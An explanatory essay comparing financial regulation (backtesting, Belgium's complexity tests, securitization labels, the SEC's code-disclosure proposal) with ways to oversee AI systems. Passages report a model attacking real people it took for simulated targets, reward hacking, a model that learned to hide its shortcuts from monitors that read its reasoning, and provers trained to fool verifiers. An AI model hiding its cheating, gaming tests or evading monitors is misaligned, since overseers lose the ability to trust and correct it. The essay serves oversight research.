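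A model can also mistake real life for a test. In July 2026, during a security exercise run by AISI, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack people who weren't part of the exercise. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues replayed the situation in simulation for *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026), and the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. They advise testers not to dismiss bad behavior merely because the model thought it was in a simulation.

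Bank supervisors knew the usual direction of the error, so they could respond with a multiplier or a floor even without knowing its exact size. AI self-tests can err in either direction, and the error can change from one model to the next, as it apparently did between two versions of Fable. A correction based on one model's record may therefore be wrong for its successor.

### Which repairs have a counterpart

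Backtesting transfers best, at least for common failures. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, a paper from OpenAI, describes a similar method. The developer takes real conversations with an earlier model, removes identifying details, and has the unreleased model answer at the same points. The rate of bad answers is a forecast that the developer can compare with the rate after release. Because the conversations are real, the model also has fewer clues that it is being tested. In its exercise with 19 categories, OpenAI did something similar with about 100,000 public conversations and compared the results with estimates from actual use. Hsu and Arnesen write that OpenAI is starting to directly track the gap between tests and real use.

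This is weaker than a bank's backtest in two respects. First, a trading loss can be measured in money, but deciding whether an answer is bad takes judgment, and in OpenAI's exercise an AI model made that judgment. (Trading results could also look better than they were, because many large banks included fees and commissions in the daily profits they used for the test, which offset some of the losses.) Second, a replay tests only one reply at a time. When an AI agent works for hours, its early choices determine what it encounters later, so old records soon stop matching what the new model would have faced.

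The larger limit is that backtesting needs failures frequent enough to count. A bank's test works because even an accurate model should fail two or three times a year. If a failure occurs once in 10 million conversations, a developer would need 25 million conversations to expect as many, and a replay of 100,000 would show none 99% of the time. Backtesting can't measure the risk of a catastrophe that has never happened.

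Backtesting in banks also came with a penalty, though Plosser and Santos note that the rules for loan models specified none for poor performance. In a theoretical paper, Sizova argues that regulators should set capital requirements and penalties together, so that banks benefit from reporting truthfully. A developer whose forecasts proved too optimistic could likewise be required to add a margin to its next forecasts or wait longer before its next release. The penalty would have to be large, because a company racing to release a model gives less weight to future penalties, much as a bank short of capital does.

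The Basel Committee's exercise with identical portfolios would be easy to copy. Several developers could run their safety tests on the same model, and several judge models could grade the same transcripts. Wide disagreement would show that the results depend heavily on which developer or judge model produced them, but the results could be wrong even if they agreed.

A counterpart to the output floor would be safeguards that a developer must keep however well its model scores, such as protection against theft of the model or monitoring of what the model does inside the company. Where failures are too rare to check an estimate against, overseers could refuse to let the developer's own estimate of the damage lower the requirement, as the Committee did for loans to large companies and other banks.

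## Requiring products to be simple

An overseer who trusts neither the maker's estimate nor a paid expert's can refuse designs that are hard to evaluate. Zuckerman's published graph would be one such restriction, but regulators have adopted cruder ones. Belgium discouraged banks from selling complicated products to households. International regulators drew up a checklist for simple securitizations, and the European Union turned a similar list into a label that reduces the capital a bank must hold.

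### Belgium's four tests

The Belgian rule covers retail structured products rather than CDOs. A retail structured product usually combines a bond or deposit with a derivative, and a formula ties the household's return to share prices or some other market measure. Belgians held about €85 billion of these products in 2010, compared with about €200 billion in regulated savings deposits. In June 2011 Belgium's market supervisor, the Financial Services and Markets Authority (FSMA), asked banks and insurers to stop selling the most complicated ones. The FSMA's *Moratorium on the distribution of particularly complex structured products* (2011) sets out four tests, and a product that fails any of them counts as "particularly complex".

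- **Underlying asset.** An ordinary investor must be able to follow it in the press or online. Well-known share indices and interest rates pass. So does a custom basket of at least 16 shares, under certain conditions. Credit default swaps and hedge funds fail.
- **Strategy.** The product must not offer a fixed return for only part of its life, expose the buyer to falls without an equal share in rises, let a tiny market move cause a large change in the payment, or advertise capital protection that is conditional.
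- **Formula.** It may contain no more than three mechanisms.
- **Disclosure.** The seller must state all costs, make clear who issued the product, and publish its market value at least quarterly.

For the third test, the FSMA counts every mechanism that involves a calculation on the performance of the underlying asset. It leaves out minimum returns and averages over time because it considers them useful to the customer. The count is only a rough measure of difficulty, since three unfamiliar mechanisms can be harder to follow than five familiar ones. It does not measure risk, and the FSMA requires any seller that mentions the moratorium in its advertising to make that clear.

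A French product shows how the tests work. *Catering to investors through product complexity* (Célérier and Vallée, 2016) describes Jayanne 4, for which the bank Crédit Agricole collected more than €2 billion in 2007. It credited 5% for each of the first three years, and another 5% for each later year only if each of four share indices was at or above its starting level. After eight years the buyer got back the original investment plus either the sum of these credits or the average gain on a basket of the four indices (capped at 100%), whichever was greater.

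The buyer could therefore earn anything from 1.8% to 9.1% a year. Jayanne 4 paid 116% of the original investment, almost the minimum. It would probably have failed the second Belgian test for two reasons: the fixed return lasted only three years, and a tiny fall in one index could cancel a year's credit. France introduced its own limit of three features in 2010, but only for products that put the buyer's capital at risk, so the limit would not have applied to Jayanne 4.

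The FSMA applies its tests whatever the product's legal form. In 2007, a European Union directive required banks to check that complex products suited their customers, but whether a product counted as complex could depend on its legal form. Célérier and Vallée point out that most retail structured products were legally investment funds, which the directive classed as "non-complex", so banks could sell them without the check.

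The moratorium is voluntary, and a firm that breaks its commitment risks only removal from a public list. If a client holds more than €500,000 with a seller, the seller may exempt the part above that amount.

### Labels for simple securitizations

The Basel Committee and the International Organization of Securities Commissions (IOSCO) published fourteen criteria for "simple, transparent and comparable" securitizations in 2015. Some concern the loans, which should be of one kind, have a performance record and not be in arrears. Others concern the structure, including the order of payments and mismatches in currency or interest rates. The rest cover the duties of the firms that run the deal and report to investors. In 2016 the Committee added two conditions for lower capital requirements, which limit how risky the loans can be and how large a share any one borrower can owe.

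The EU law that created the "simple, transparent and standardised" (STS) label has applied since 2019. It also bans re-securitization, with narrow exceptions, even for deals without the label. The next table applies the main STS tests to a pool of 5,000 home loans from one lender and to a typical CDO-squared from 2006.

| Test | Home loans | CDO-squared |
|---|---|---|
| No tranches of other deals in the pool | Passes | Fails |
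| One type of asset | Passes | Usually fails |
| Five years of default data on similar assets | Passes if the loan type is established | Usually fails |
| No manager trading the assets at will | Passes | Often fails |
| No asset in default at the time of sale | Can pass | Can pass |
| Currency and interest-rate risks hedged | Can pass | Can pass |
| Seller keeps a share of the risk | Can pass | Can pass |
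| Cash-flow model available to buyers | Can pass | Can pass, but has to cover every deal underneath |

A well-advised seller could satisfy the later tests with either product. The early tests are harder to get around because they depend on what is in the pool. The ban on re-securitization also has the strongest evidence supporting it. In simulations by Coval and colleagues, the second layer of tranching caused most of the fragility. Among deals from 2006, AAA tranches from the second layer failed far more often than those from the first.

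The law excludes home loans that a lender marketed on the understanding that the borrower's information might not be verified. But the label sets no limit on how likely borrowers are to default. Separate capital rules exclude very risky pools, yet a labeled pool can still consist entirely of honestly made loans in one overheated housing market.

### Did complexity harm buyers?

Célérier and Vallée analyzed 53,541 retail products, worth about €1.45 trillion, that banks in 16 European countries issued between 2002 and 2010. They used a program to measure the complexity of each payment formula from its description in three ways: the number of features, the number of scenarios that could affect the final payment, and the length of the text. They also recorded each product's "headline rate", the yearly return in the best case, which sellers advertise.

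Complexity rose over the period and did not visibly drop during the financial crisis. More complex products had higher headline rates and more often exposed the buyer to a complete loss. They earned the banks larger markups and performed worse for investors. Savings banks, whose customers tend to have lower incomes, sold more complex products than commercial banks did.

When interest rates fell, headline rates rose further above market rates, and products became more complex and riskier. Banks also earned more on complicated designs. The explanation that complex products simply shared risk in ways buyers wanted does not predict the first pattern or explain the second. *Catering to Investors Through Security Design* (Celerier and Vallee, 2017), the published version, concludes that complexity is a by-product of selling to people who want higher yields. The evidence on performance is thinner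 than the evidence on design, because data on final payments were available for only 46% of the matured products without interim payments.

Disclosure rules may have made this worse. From 2007, sellers in the EU had to disclose their commissions and management fees, and Célérier and Vallée suggest that this gave banks more reason to hide their profit in the formula.

*Complexity in Structured Finance* (Andra Ghent, Walter Torous and Rossen Valkanov, 2019) measured the complexity of US mortgage deals from features such as the number of tranches and the length of the prospectus. Securities from more complex deals defaulted more often. Among AAA securities, a one-standard-deviation increase in complexity was associated with an 18% increase in defaults, yet buyers did not receive higher yields. *Complexity and Loan Performance* (Craig Furfine, 2014) found that commercial mortgages in more complex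 deals performed worse than similar loans in simpler ones.

Dividing a mortgage into more tranches does not make a shopping center's owner default, so the complex deals in Furfine's study must have received worse loans. Either sellers chose those loans deliberately, or nobody screened loans carefully when buyers could not follow the deal. A simplicity rule might therefore only move the bad loans into simple deals. Only buyers who checked the loans would then gain something, because bad loans are easier to find in a simple deal.

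### What happened after the rules

*Belgium's moratorium on retail structured products dissected*, a market report on Risk.net, reported predictions that the rule would end Belgium's small market in reverse convertibles, which pay high interest but leave the buyer with the losses if a share falls. The FSMA's *Introductory Brochure* says the moratorium substantially reduced the complexity of what consumers buy. The trade publication SRP reported that the FSMA rejected 46 products in 2014 (*Belgium's watchdog banned 46 products in 2014 under moratorium*). These rejections show that the tests kept some products off the market, but not whether Belgian households earned more as a result.

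Sellers also found a way to add complexity without raising the count. A custom share index can enter the formula as a single underlying asset, however complicated the rules for choosing and weighting its shares. For example, a bank might design an index that subtracts 5% a year in place of the dividends the shares actually pay. If the shares return 6% including dividends, the index rises by about 1%. Derivatives on such an index are cheap, so the bank can offer an impressive percentage of the index's gains with a simple formula.

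In 2020 the FSMA rejected 12 of the 38 products with new features it analyzed, and SRP attributes many of the rejections to the banks' own indices (house indices). The FSMA rejected four more products linked to such indices in 2021. In June 2022, according to SRP (2023), the FSMA wrote to sellers recommending that they stop using house indices designed to improve the potential payoff. It could respond because it was still reviewing products individually, a decade after introducing the moratorium as a temporary measure. Without that review, a fixed limit of three mechanisms would have let the indices through.

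The EU label has increased the volume of securitization less than its supporters hoped. Critics cited in EUbusiness' *EU Council and Parliament strike deal to revitalise EU securitisation market* (2026) blame strict capital rules and high compliance costs for keeping the market far below its pre-crisis peak. Even if labeled products had no losses, little of that could be credited to the label, because Europe's simpler products had already done well without it. European Commission figures from 2015 put the peak default rate of AAA European securitizations at 0.1%, against 16% for AAA US mortgage securities.

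Legislation has put more pressure on the label than evasion has. In 2021 the EU extended the label to certain synthetic securitizations, in which a bank keeps its loans and pays investors to take part of the risk. EU negotiators provisionally agreed on a broader reform on October 21, 2026. It would create another category, "resilient", for securitizations with extra protection, and cut capital requirements for securitizations classed as low-risk. It would also let insurers take part in labeled synthetic deals and reduce the due diligence required of investors. The Brussels Times' *New EU securitisation deal balances simpler lending with tougher risk controls* (2026) reports that the Council and Parliament must still finalize and formally approve the text.

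The possible savings are large. The lowest risk weight for a senior tranche has been 15% without the label and 10% with it. For tranches that are both STS and resilient, Parliament's draft would set the minimum at 4%, the Commission's at 5% and the Council's at 6%, according to GlobalCapital's *European Parliament comes to securitization's aid*.

| Senior tranche | Lowest risk weight | Capital per $100, at 8% |
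|---|---|---|
| EU, no label | 15% | $1.20 |
| EU, STS label | 10% | $0.80 |
| Negotiating positions for STS and resilient | 4–6% | $0.32–0.48 |

The 2001 rule required US banks to hold $1.60 of capital per $100 of AAA tranches. The comparison makes the old rule look slightly stricter than it was, because banks today must hold capital worth more than 8% of their risk-weighted assets. Even so, a simple design may soon earn a larger capital discount than a top rating did before the crash. Deals without the label would gain little. Orrick's *EU Securitisation Regulation and Capital Requirements Regulation Reform Proposals* (2025), a law firm's analysis, described the Council's position as "neutral to negative" for them.

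### When a label becomes a rating

The official reason for the discount is that simplicity reduces what the Council of the EU, in its December 2025 draft, calls agency risk and model risk. These are roughly the risks that the seller may take advantage of the buyer and that the calculation may be wrong. Neither is the risk that borrowers cannot pay. EU law warns investors not to rely mechanically on the label, but a bank gets the lower risk weight if the deal meets the conditions, whatever the bank has learned about the loans. The label therefore works partly as a license in Partnoy's sense.

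Sellers certify their own deals and may pay an outside firm to verify them. The law forbids the firm to charge more for a favorable answer, but the seller still chooses the firm. The 2026 agreement would put these firms under EU-level supervision. They have less room to be generous than a rating committee had, because two verifiers can hardly disagree about whether a pool contains tranches of other deals, though they have more room when judging whether loans are similar enough to count as one type.

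Simplicity rules also disadvantage buyers with unusual needs. A company with income in three currencies may want a product that pays only when all three fall, and separate simple products would cost it more. Some buyers also seem better able to handle complexity. In Brazil, complex structured products earned lower returns on average, but investors with more market experience did better with them. Belgium's exemption for wealthy clients reflects this idea, but wealth is a poor measure of understanding, as the many large banks that bought AAA tranches showed.

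A rule can also be too easy to satisfy. In the model by Arora and colleagues, sellers could plant bad loans in ordinary CDOs with one layer and full disclosure, and counting mechanisms would not detect them. A 30-year mortgage to someone who cannot afford it would also satisfy a simplicity rule, since it is about as simple as a financial product gets.

### Readable code and designs

Engineers have long written rules to keep software simple. Gerard Holzmann of NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory published ten of them in *The Power of Ten* (2006), for programs whose failure could be disastrous. They require every loop to have a fixed upper limit on its repetitions, forbid functions from calling themselves directly or through other functions, and limit each function to a printed page, about 60 lines. A program that follows the rules may still do the wrong thing, but a reviewer or an automated tool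 can at least confirm that none of its loops will run forever.

These rules make some programs longer and slower, and much ordinary software breaks them. They should be easier to follow when an AI model writes the code, because no programmer has to do the extra work. They also share the weakness of the Belgian count, although this parallel is an inference. He and colleagues measured growth in code changes, and a company could respond to such growth by capping every change at 35 lines. A model could then divide one large change into ten short ones. Each would be easy to read, but the reviewer would still have to work out what they do together.

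For AI systems that make decisions directly, how much performance a readable design sacrifices depends on the task. Cynthia Rudin argued in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019) that developers often give up little accuracy by using a model that people can read in full. One of her examples is a list of three rules, based on age, sex and prior offenses, that predicts rearrest about as accurately as COMPAS, a commercial tool whose formula is secret. Her argument is strongest for tabular data whose variables have clear meanings. No one has found a similarly readable model that can replace a language model, so a law requiring language models to be fully readable would in practice ban them.

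Lawmakers have asked for less. The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for the organizations using them to interpret the output. This requirement allows many kinds of system, but it is a less definite test for an inspector to apply than a limit on loops.

Another option is to leave the design alone and train the model to write answers that people can check. Jan Hendrik Kirchner, Yining Chen and colleagues at OpenAI tried this with school mathematics problems in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (2024). They trained a small model, the verifier, to predict whether a solution was correct. A larger model, the prover, learned in some rounds to write correct solutions that the verifier would accept, and in others to write wrong ones that would fool it. They then trained the verifier on both kinds. Over successive rounds, people with little time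 judged the honest solutions more accurately but were worse at spotting the deceptive ones.

Training for readability produced only about half the gain in accuracy that training for correct answers alone did. The problems in those experiments are now far too easy to test a leading model, and the size of the loss may not carry over. A developer could avoid some of the loss by having one model find a solution and another rewrite it clearly. This is safe in one respect for code or a mathematical argument, because the developer can use the rewritten version and discard the original. But a rewritten version of a model's reasoning is only a description, and the reasoning that produced the decision may have been different.

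### Google's accidental penalty

In 2026, Google came across a case of this difference between reasoning and its appearance. Developers read a model's written reasoning for signs of cheating. One common form is the "reward hack", in which a model earns a high score without doing the task as intended, for instance by making a program pass its tests without fixing the fault.

Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a training run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to the model's written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model openly discussed fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. They use the episode to illustrate why Google does not penalize what a model writes in its reasoning.

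Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes the run in a passage quoted by Cheng (2026) in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. The run was small and not part of any production model. Google measured open discussion by the frequency of terms related to hacking. While that frequency fell, features of the solutions associated with shortcuts became 26% more common. Someone who read only the reasoning would have concluded that the problem was shrinking, though it was probably growing.

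If shortcuts became 26% more common, there were 126 at the end of training for every 100 at the start, and the number taken silently rose from 11 to 46. This conversion is rough because Google's 26% refers to features of the solutions, not to confirmed shortcuts.

In a comparable run where the grader could not see the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts at about the same rate, so the penalty is probably why the model stopped mentioning them in the original run. The increase in shortcuts may have come from longer training on tasks the model could cheat on, rather than from the penalty. Google analyzed the run after the fact and did not design it as an experiment, so the exact percentages may not apply to other models.

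Earlier experiments make the result more credible. In 2025, researchers had a weaker model read a stronger model's reasoning as it wrote code. The weaker model caught cheating far more often than a monitor that saw only actions and output. When the researchers rewarded the stronger model for reasoning that the weaker model found acceptable, its behavior improved at first. With more training, it kept cheating but stopped mentioning it in its reasoning.

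Some models may need little training to do this. Cheng reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro can control what appears in its written reasoning better than any current model, and that nobody knew this at its release because no test for it existed yet. The UK institute found that models can solve harder problems without writing anything down. Both findings limit how much an overseer can infer from written reasoning that shows no problems.

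### Rules about the object and rewards for its appearance

The Google penalty and the ban on re-securitization both aimed to remove something harmful. A seller can satisfy the ban only by leaving tranches out of the pool, but the model could reduce its penalty either by taking fewer shortcuts or by writing less about them, and writing less was apparently easier to learn. Before adopting a readability requirement, an overseer can ask whether the maker could meet it without changing anything the overseer cares about.

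By this standard, a limit on loop repetitions is a good rule, because a tool can check the program itself. A limit on function length is weaker, because a programmer can satisfy it by splitting a confusing function into several shorter ones that are still confusing. Rewarding a model for explanations that reviewers like is weaker still, because an attractive explanation may have little to do with the work. The Belgian limit falls somewhere in the middle, because it applied to real contracts but left out the rules of the index.

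A poor measure becomes more dangerous the more often a product is revised against it. A bank might redesign a product several times before the FSMA accepts it, while training adjusts a model over thousands of attempts, and each adjustment can reinforce a slightly better disguise. A developer may therefore get more from a model's written reasoning by reading it but leaving it out of the reward. If the reasoning shows that the model cheated, the developer can fix the task or test that rewarded cheating. But if the developer keeps changing the training until the monitor finds nothing, the process still somewhat favors models whose reasoning hides cheating.

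A rule requiring simplicity is harder to write for reasoning than for code, but developers could restrict how a model computes, for example by making any long chain of reasoning pass through text. OpenAI may be moving the other way. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026), a repost of press reports, describes a technique called "recurrent depth" that lets OpenAI's Astra model work outside the usual sequential reasoning. Banning the technique would limit how much a model could work out without producing text, but it would not guarantee that the text was truthful, and developers would lose whatever performance the technique adds.

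### Simplifying the surroundings

AI systems are hard to check partly because of the world they work in. A robot on an ordinary factory floor has to recognize objects, understand speech and avoid people, and engineers cannot list everything it might meet. One proposal is to redesign parts of the economy so that automated systems there face fewer surprises.

Digital electronics is the model for this. The voltage on a wire can take any value, but engineers design circuits so that it settles near one of two levels, and everyone who builds on those circuits can treat the wire as a zero or a one. Cosmic rays flip bits so rarely that programmers can usually ignore the physics.

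A fully automated factory could work in a similar way. Its designers would choose an area where no person needs to make decisions, lay it out with fixed paths and markers that machines can easily detect, and specify what may enter or leave. The specification would cover both the goods going out and hazards such as toxic emissions. Within those limits, the machines could reorganize the work without human approval for each change.

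Like Zuckerman's graph, this setting is chosen to be easy to analyze. The approach would suit a factory better than a hospital, which exists to treat unpredictable people. It also concentrates the risk in the specification, because a factory that complies can still poison its neighbors if the designers forgot to list a pollutant.

The simplicity would also give little direct help to a human inspector. The software inside could be written in a language no person can read, as long as automated tools can establish that it obeys the specification. People would give up understanding the interior in exchange for having fewer things to understand at its boundary.

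## Contracts and code that a machine can check

The waterfall that divides a structured product's cash among its tranches is a calculation, but before the crisis buyers received its rules as legal prose. In 2010 the SEC proposed that issuers also file the rules as a program that anyone could run.

### The SEC's Python proposal

The proposal, published in the Federal Register (2010), would have required most issuers of asset-backed securities to file the waterfall as Python source code. An investor would download the program, load data on the individual loans, and enter assumptions about interest rates, early repayments, defaults and losses. The program would then calculate every payment to every tranche until the deal's final date. The issuer would also supply sample inputs and outputs so the investor could check that the program ran correctly.

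Large institutions already valued these securities by simulating many possible futures for the loans and running the resulting cash through the waterfall. An investor without the issuer's model first had to turn the prose into code. The SEC thought that this was often impossible in the time available, especially for small institutions, and that some investors would make mistakes while others would rely on the rating instead. It conceded that even with the program, investors would still need their own forecasts of how borrowers would behave.

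### A waterfall in five lines

The invented deal below has two tranches, Class A and Class B. In the pseudocode, `pay` covers as much of a claim as the remaining cash allows.

| Contract wording | Pseudocode |
|---|---|
| A Trigger Event exists while losses exceed 5% of the pool balance. | `trigger = losses > 0.05 * pool_balance` |
| Collections shall be applied first to interest due on Class A; | `pay(A_interest)` |
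| second, unless a Trigger Event exists, to interest due on Class B; | `if not trigger: pay(B_interest)` |
| third, to principal of Class A until paid in full; | `pay(A_principal)` |
| fourth, to any unpaid interest on Class B, and then to its principal. | `pay(B_interest); pay(B_principal)` |

The pool began with $100 million of loans. Borrowers have repaid $26 million, all of which went to Class A, and another $4 million has been lost, which leaves $70 million. Class A is still owed $54 million at 6% a year, and Class B is owed $20 million at 9%. This month $2 million comes in.

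A lawyer can write "pool balance" in a contract and never notice that it could mean the original $100 million or the current $70 million. A program that implements the contract will not run until someone sets `pool_balance` to one of those values.

| | Original balance | Current balance |
|---|---|---|
| Losses as a share of the balance | 4% | 5.7% |
| Trigger Event | No | Yes |
| Class A interest | $270,000 | $270,000 |
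| Class B interest | $150,000 | $0 |
| Class A principal | $1,580,000 | $1,730,000 |

The choice moves $150,000 this month. If the test uses the current balance, the trigger will also stay on in later months, even if no other borrower defaults, because the pool keeps shrinking while past losses stay the same.

Whoever writes the code has to make this choice but need not tell anyone. The issuer's programmer might use the original balance while the trustee, who distributes the cash, uses the current one.

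### Why issuers objected

The American Securitization Forum's *Supplemental Comment Letter* (2010) sets out its members' views separately because the trade group, which had more than 340 member firms, could not agree on a response. Issuers objected most to the liability. A program that accepts an investor's own assumptions is a forecasting tool, and issuers feared being sued over its forecasts. They warned that this would drive deals into the private market, where liability is lighter.

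They also pointed out that virtually no issuer had such a program, since banks and software vendors build them, and that existing models deliberately leave out rare contingencies. One issuer compared a program as exact as the SEC wanted to "a map as big as the city it seeks to depict." Their complaint that nobody in the industry used Python was weaker. *Proposing Release on Asset-Backed Securities* (Hsu, 2010), an SEC memo, records that Bank of New York Mellon brought the agency a sample waterfall written in Python that July.

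Much of the dispute came from the proposal's unclear scope. Vendors in the trade group estimated that the rules of a typical deal take between a few hundred and several thousand lines of code, while the engine that projects cash from the loans can exceed half a million. A rule limited to the waterfall would have cost far less and required no forecasts from the issuer. Re-securitizations would still have been awkward, because different issuers' programs would have had to work together, and older deals had no programs. Investors supported the proposal, and some asked whether a deal too complicated to model should be sold at all.

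The law professor Ryan Bubb raised a different objection in a report attached to Cheng's *Meeting with Representatives of Intex Solutions, Inc* (2015), another SEC memo. He argued that issuers already had to disclose the loan data and the contract terms, so buyers needed only software, which they could license from Intex, Bloomberg and others. Intex paid for the report and stood to lose business under the rule. The argument is still reasonable, but a vendor's program does not bind the issuer or the trustee.

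### Making the code the contract

A CDO has many descriptions. The banker has a mathematical model, the lawyers write a contract and a prospectus, investors use prediction software, and the trustee uses its own spreadsheet or program to pay out cash. In *Too Complex to Depict?* (2012), the law professor Henry Hu argued that some products are too complex for an issuer to describe accurately in words. He wanted investors to receive more of the underlying facts instead of relying on the issuer's description.

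Mayrell (2014), in *Too Complex to Perceive?*, argues that more disclosure can make things worse, since each additional document is another version of the deal that a court might enforce. He proposes that the parties write the waterfall as code, use that code to make the payments, and name it in the legal document as the binding contract. Construction contracts already work this way, referring to the architect's blueprints instead of describing every door in words.

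Making the code binding would settle the meaning of "pool balance" in the invented deal on the day of signing, but it would also make any programming error binding. In 2016 investors put about $150 million of cryptocurrency into The DAO, a fund whose terms gave its code priority over any description of it. An attacker found a flaw that let the same withdrawal repeat before the program updated the balance, and took roughly a third of the money. The operators of the underlying network then overrode the code by rewriting the network's records to return the funds.

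Code also cannot replace every judgment in a CDO, though it can record people's decisions and apply their consequences. Mayrell notes that the trustee and the manager often have to decide whether a missed payment counts as a default, and that in some deals the manager trades the assets.

### What the 2014 rule kept

The SEC dropped the program from a revised proposal in 2011 and left it out of the final rule in 2014. Cadwalader's *At Long Last—SEC Adopts Final Regulation AB II* lists it among the most controversial parts of the plan, along with extending the disclosures to private offerings, which the SEC also left out. According to Skadden's *SEC Adopts Final Regulation AB II Rules* (2014), both ideas formally remained open.

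The rule kept the requirement for loan-level data. Issuers must publish standardized, machine-readable information on each loan behind securities backed by home mortgages, commercial mortgages, car loans and car leases, and update it regularly (SEC, 2014). They must also give investors at least three business days to study a deal. Investors therefore receive the program's inputs in machine-readable form, but its rules are still written in prose.

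The rule has applied to almost no home mortgage deals. The SEC (2025) found that no private issuer had registered one with it since June 2013. Nearly all such deals now take place in a private market open only to large institutions. Issuers often blame the rule's data requirements, which run to 270 items per mortgage, and in October 2025 the SEC asked whether to relax them. The requirements cannot have caused the halt in registered deals, which began more than a year before the rule, but they may have prolonged it. Registered car-loan deals have continued throughout under a similar rule.

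### Did anyone use the data?

The case of Ambac, an American bond insurer, can be used to test whether investors use detailed disclosure. By 2007 Ambac had insured about $29 billion of CDO tranches. Unlike most firms with such exposure, it had to disclose its largest positions every quarter, and investors could generally obtain each CDO's terms and monthly reports on its assets. Bartlett (2010), in *Inefficiencies in the Information Thicket*, examined what happened in 2008 when rating agencies cut six of these tranches, worth over $8 billion, straight from the top grade to below investment grade.

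Two of the downgrades coincided with other bad news about Ambac. After the other four, its share price, short selling of its shares and the cost of insuring its debt showed no significant reaction. Its shares were so volatile by then that the test could have missed a moderate reaction, and some investors may have expected the downgrades. The share price did react when Ambac reported their effect in its quarterly results.

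Investors had done better at pricing a simpler exposure. In January 2001 a rating agency downgraded Pacific Gas & Electric, a utility whose bonds Ambac and its rival MBIA had insured, and both insurers' shares fell immediately. But Ambac's fell further at first, although MBIA had disclosed an exposure eight times as large. Share prices did not reflect the difference until January 17, nearly four weeks after the insurers' press releases.

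Bartlett concludes that the CDO data was probably harder to collect than to analyze, and that individual CDOs attracted little attention. A standard, machine-readable format would make such data easier to collect.

Disclosure can also change what the maker does, whether or not buyers read it. Since January 2013, banks that borrow from the European Central Bank against asset-backed securities have had to report on every underlying loan in a standard format. Ertan, Loumioti and Wittenberg-Moerman (2017), in *Enhancing Loan Quality through Transparency*, compared 974,717 loans that 37 banks made to small and medium-sized companies before and after coming under this rule. The average default rate was 7%, and the later loans were about 2 percentage points less likely to be in default. The banks also expected to lose less on those that did default.

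The result held when the researchers compared the later loans with loans made in the same months by banks that were not yet reporting, so it can't be explained only by the later loans having had less time to go wrong. The cost of insuring the reporting banks' debt also fell, which suggests that they had not just moved their bad loans out of sight, since investors should then have judged the banks to be riskier. The improvement was greatest at banks that collected the most information and where outsiders could most easily compare banks. A later central bank working paper, Kang (2020), finds that reporting banks also began to offer more similar loan terms across their regions.

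European banks were keeping about 90% of these securities when the rule began, so not many outside investors had reason to study the data before buying. Having to fill in the forms probably made the banks examine their borrowers more closely.

### Correct arithmetic on false inputs

Tricolor, a Texas company that sold used cars and lent buyers the money, collapsed in September 2025. In December, federal prosecutors alleged that it had pledged the same loans to more than one lender and altered the records of bad loans to make them look eligible. They said it claimed about $2.2 billion of collateral but had only about $1.4 billion. Two of its executives pleaded guilty.

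A perfect waterfall program would not have helped Tricolor's lenders, because it would only have calculated who should receive cash from loans that someone else also owned. More data would not have helped either if the company invented it. A computer could have found the duplicates by comparing the lenders' files, but no lender had the others' files. A shared registry that numbered each loan and rejected a second pledge would have caught them. To catch the altered records, someone would have had to check a sample against evidence that Tricolor did not control, such as the borrowers' bank statements.

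### When the maker is cleverer than the checker

Formal verification covers every possible input to a waterfall program, while running the program shows an investor only what it does with the inputs tried so far. Someone writes a specification, which states in a precise logical language what the program must do, and then a proof that the program always does it. Another program, the proof checker, confirms that each step of the proof follows from earlier ones by a fixed rule.

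For the invented deal, a specification might require that the program never pay out more than it receives, leave no cash undistributed while a tranche is still owed money, and always pay Class A's interest first. A programmer could prove that the program meets these requirements for any amount of cash and any history of losses.

The checker can be far less capable than the maker. Finding two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 1,000,036,000,099 is slow work by hand, but anyone can check in a minute that 1,000,003 and 1,000,033 work. Likewise, a checker can follow the steps of a proof without the great ingenuity the maker may have needed to find them.

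AI systems demonstrated this in 2026. OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. According to OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (October 2026), the proof was complete on October 18, and a version in Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs, followed the next day. In November, an AI disproof of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, which concerns paths along the edges of high-dimensional shapes, also passed Lean's checker, as the researcher Sophie Huiberts reported. The same checker worked in two unrelated fields, and its results did not depend on whether the models were honest.

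We can infer a clear contrast with finance. A rating committee asked investors to trust its conclusion, whereas a formal proof comes with everything needed to check it. No general method can find every hidden defect in an arbitrary product, but the overseer doesn't need such a method, because the maker has to supply a proof and the overseer can refuse any product that lacks one.

### What people still have to read

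Software that has been proved correct can still have bugs if the specification is wrong, if the proof relies on false assumptions about everything around the program, or if the tools that check the proof are faulty. In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017), Pedro Fonseca and colleagues tested three verified systems for coordinating computers over a network and found 16 bugs. Eleven were in unverified code that connected the systems to the network and the disk, three were in specifications, and two were in the verification tools. None of the 16 was in the parts that the proofs covered.

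Both readings of "pool balance" satisfy all the requirements listed above for the invented waterfall. Either program could therefore be proved correct, and Class B investors could still lose $150,000 a month under a reading they never agreed to. In a standard textbook example, the specification for a sorting program requires only that the output be in order, so a program that deletes the whole list satisfies it.

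Such gaps are common even in mathematics, where definitions are unusually precise. In *miniF2F-Lean Revisited* (2025), Azim Ospanov, Farzan Farnia and Roozbeh Yousefzadeh re-examined 488 competition problems long used to test AI provers. In more than half of them, the formal statement did not match the problem in words. AI models have also been unreliable at writing specifications. When the *VERINA* benchmark appeared in 2025, the best model wrote a sound and complete specification for only 51% of its programming tasks. Models have improved greatly since, but a checker cannot determine whether a specification expresses what its author wanted.

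Reading the specification also takes real work. The original verified version of the operating-system kernel seL4 has about 8,700 lines of code, and its specification has about 4,900. The proof took about 200,000 lines, but nobody has to read those. At a company where AI writes most of the code, reading specifications instead of code would still reduce the reading considerably, though not to a page or two.

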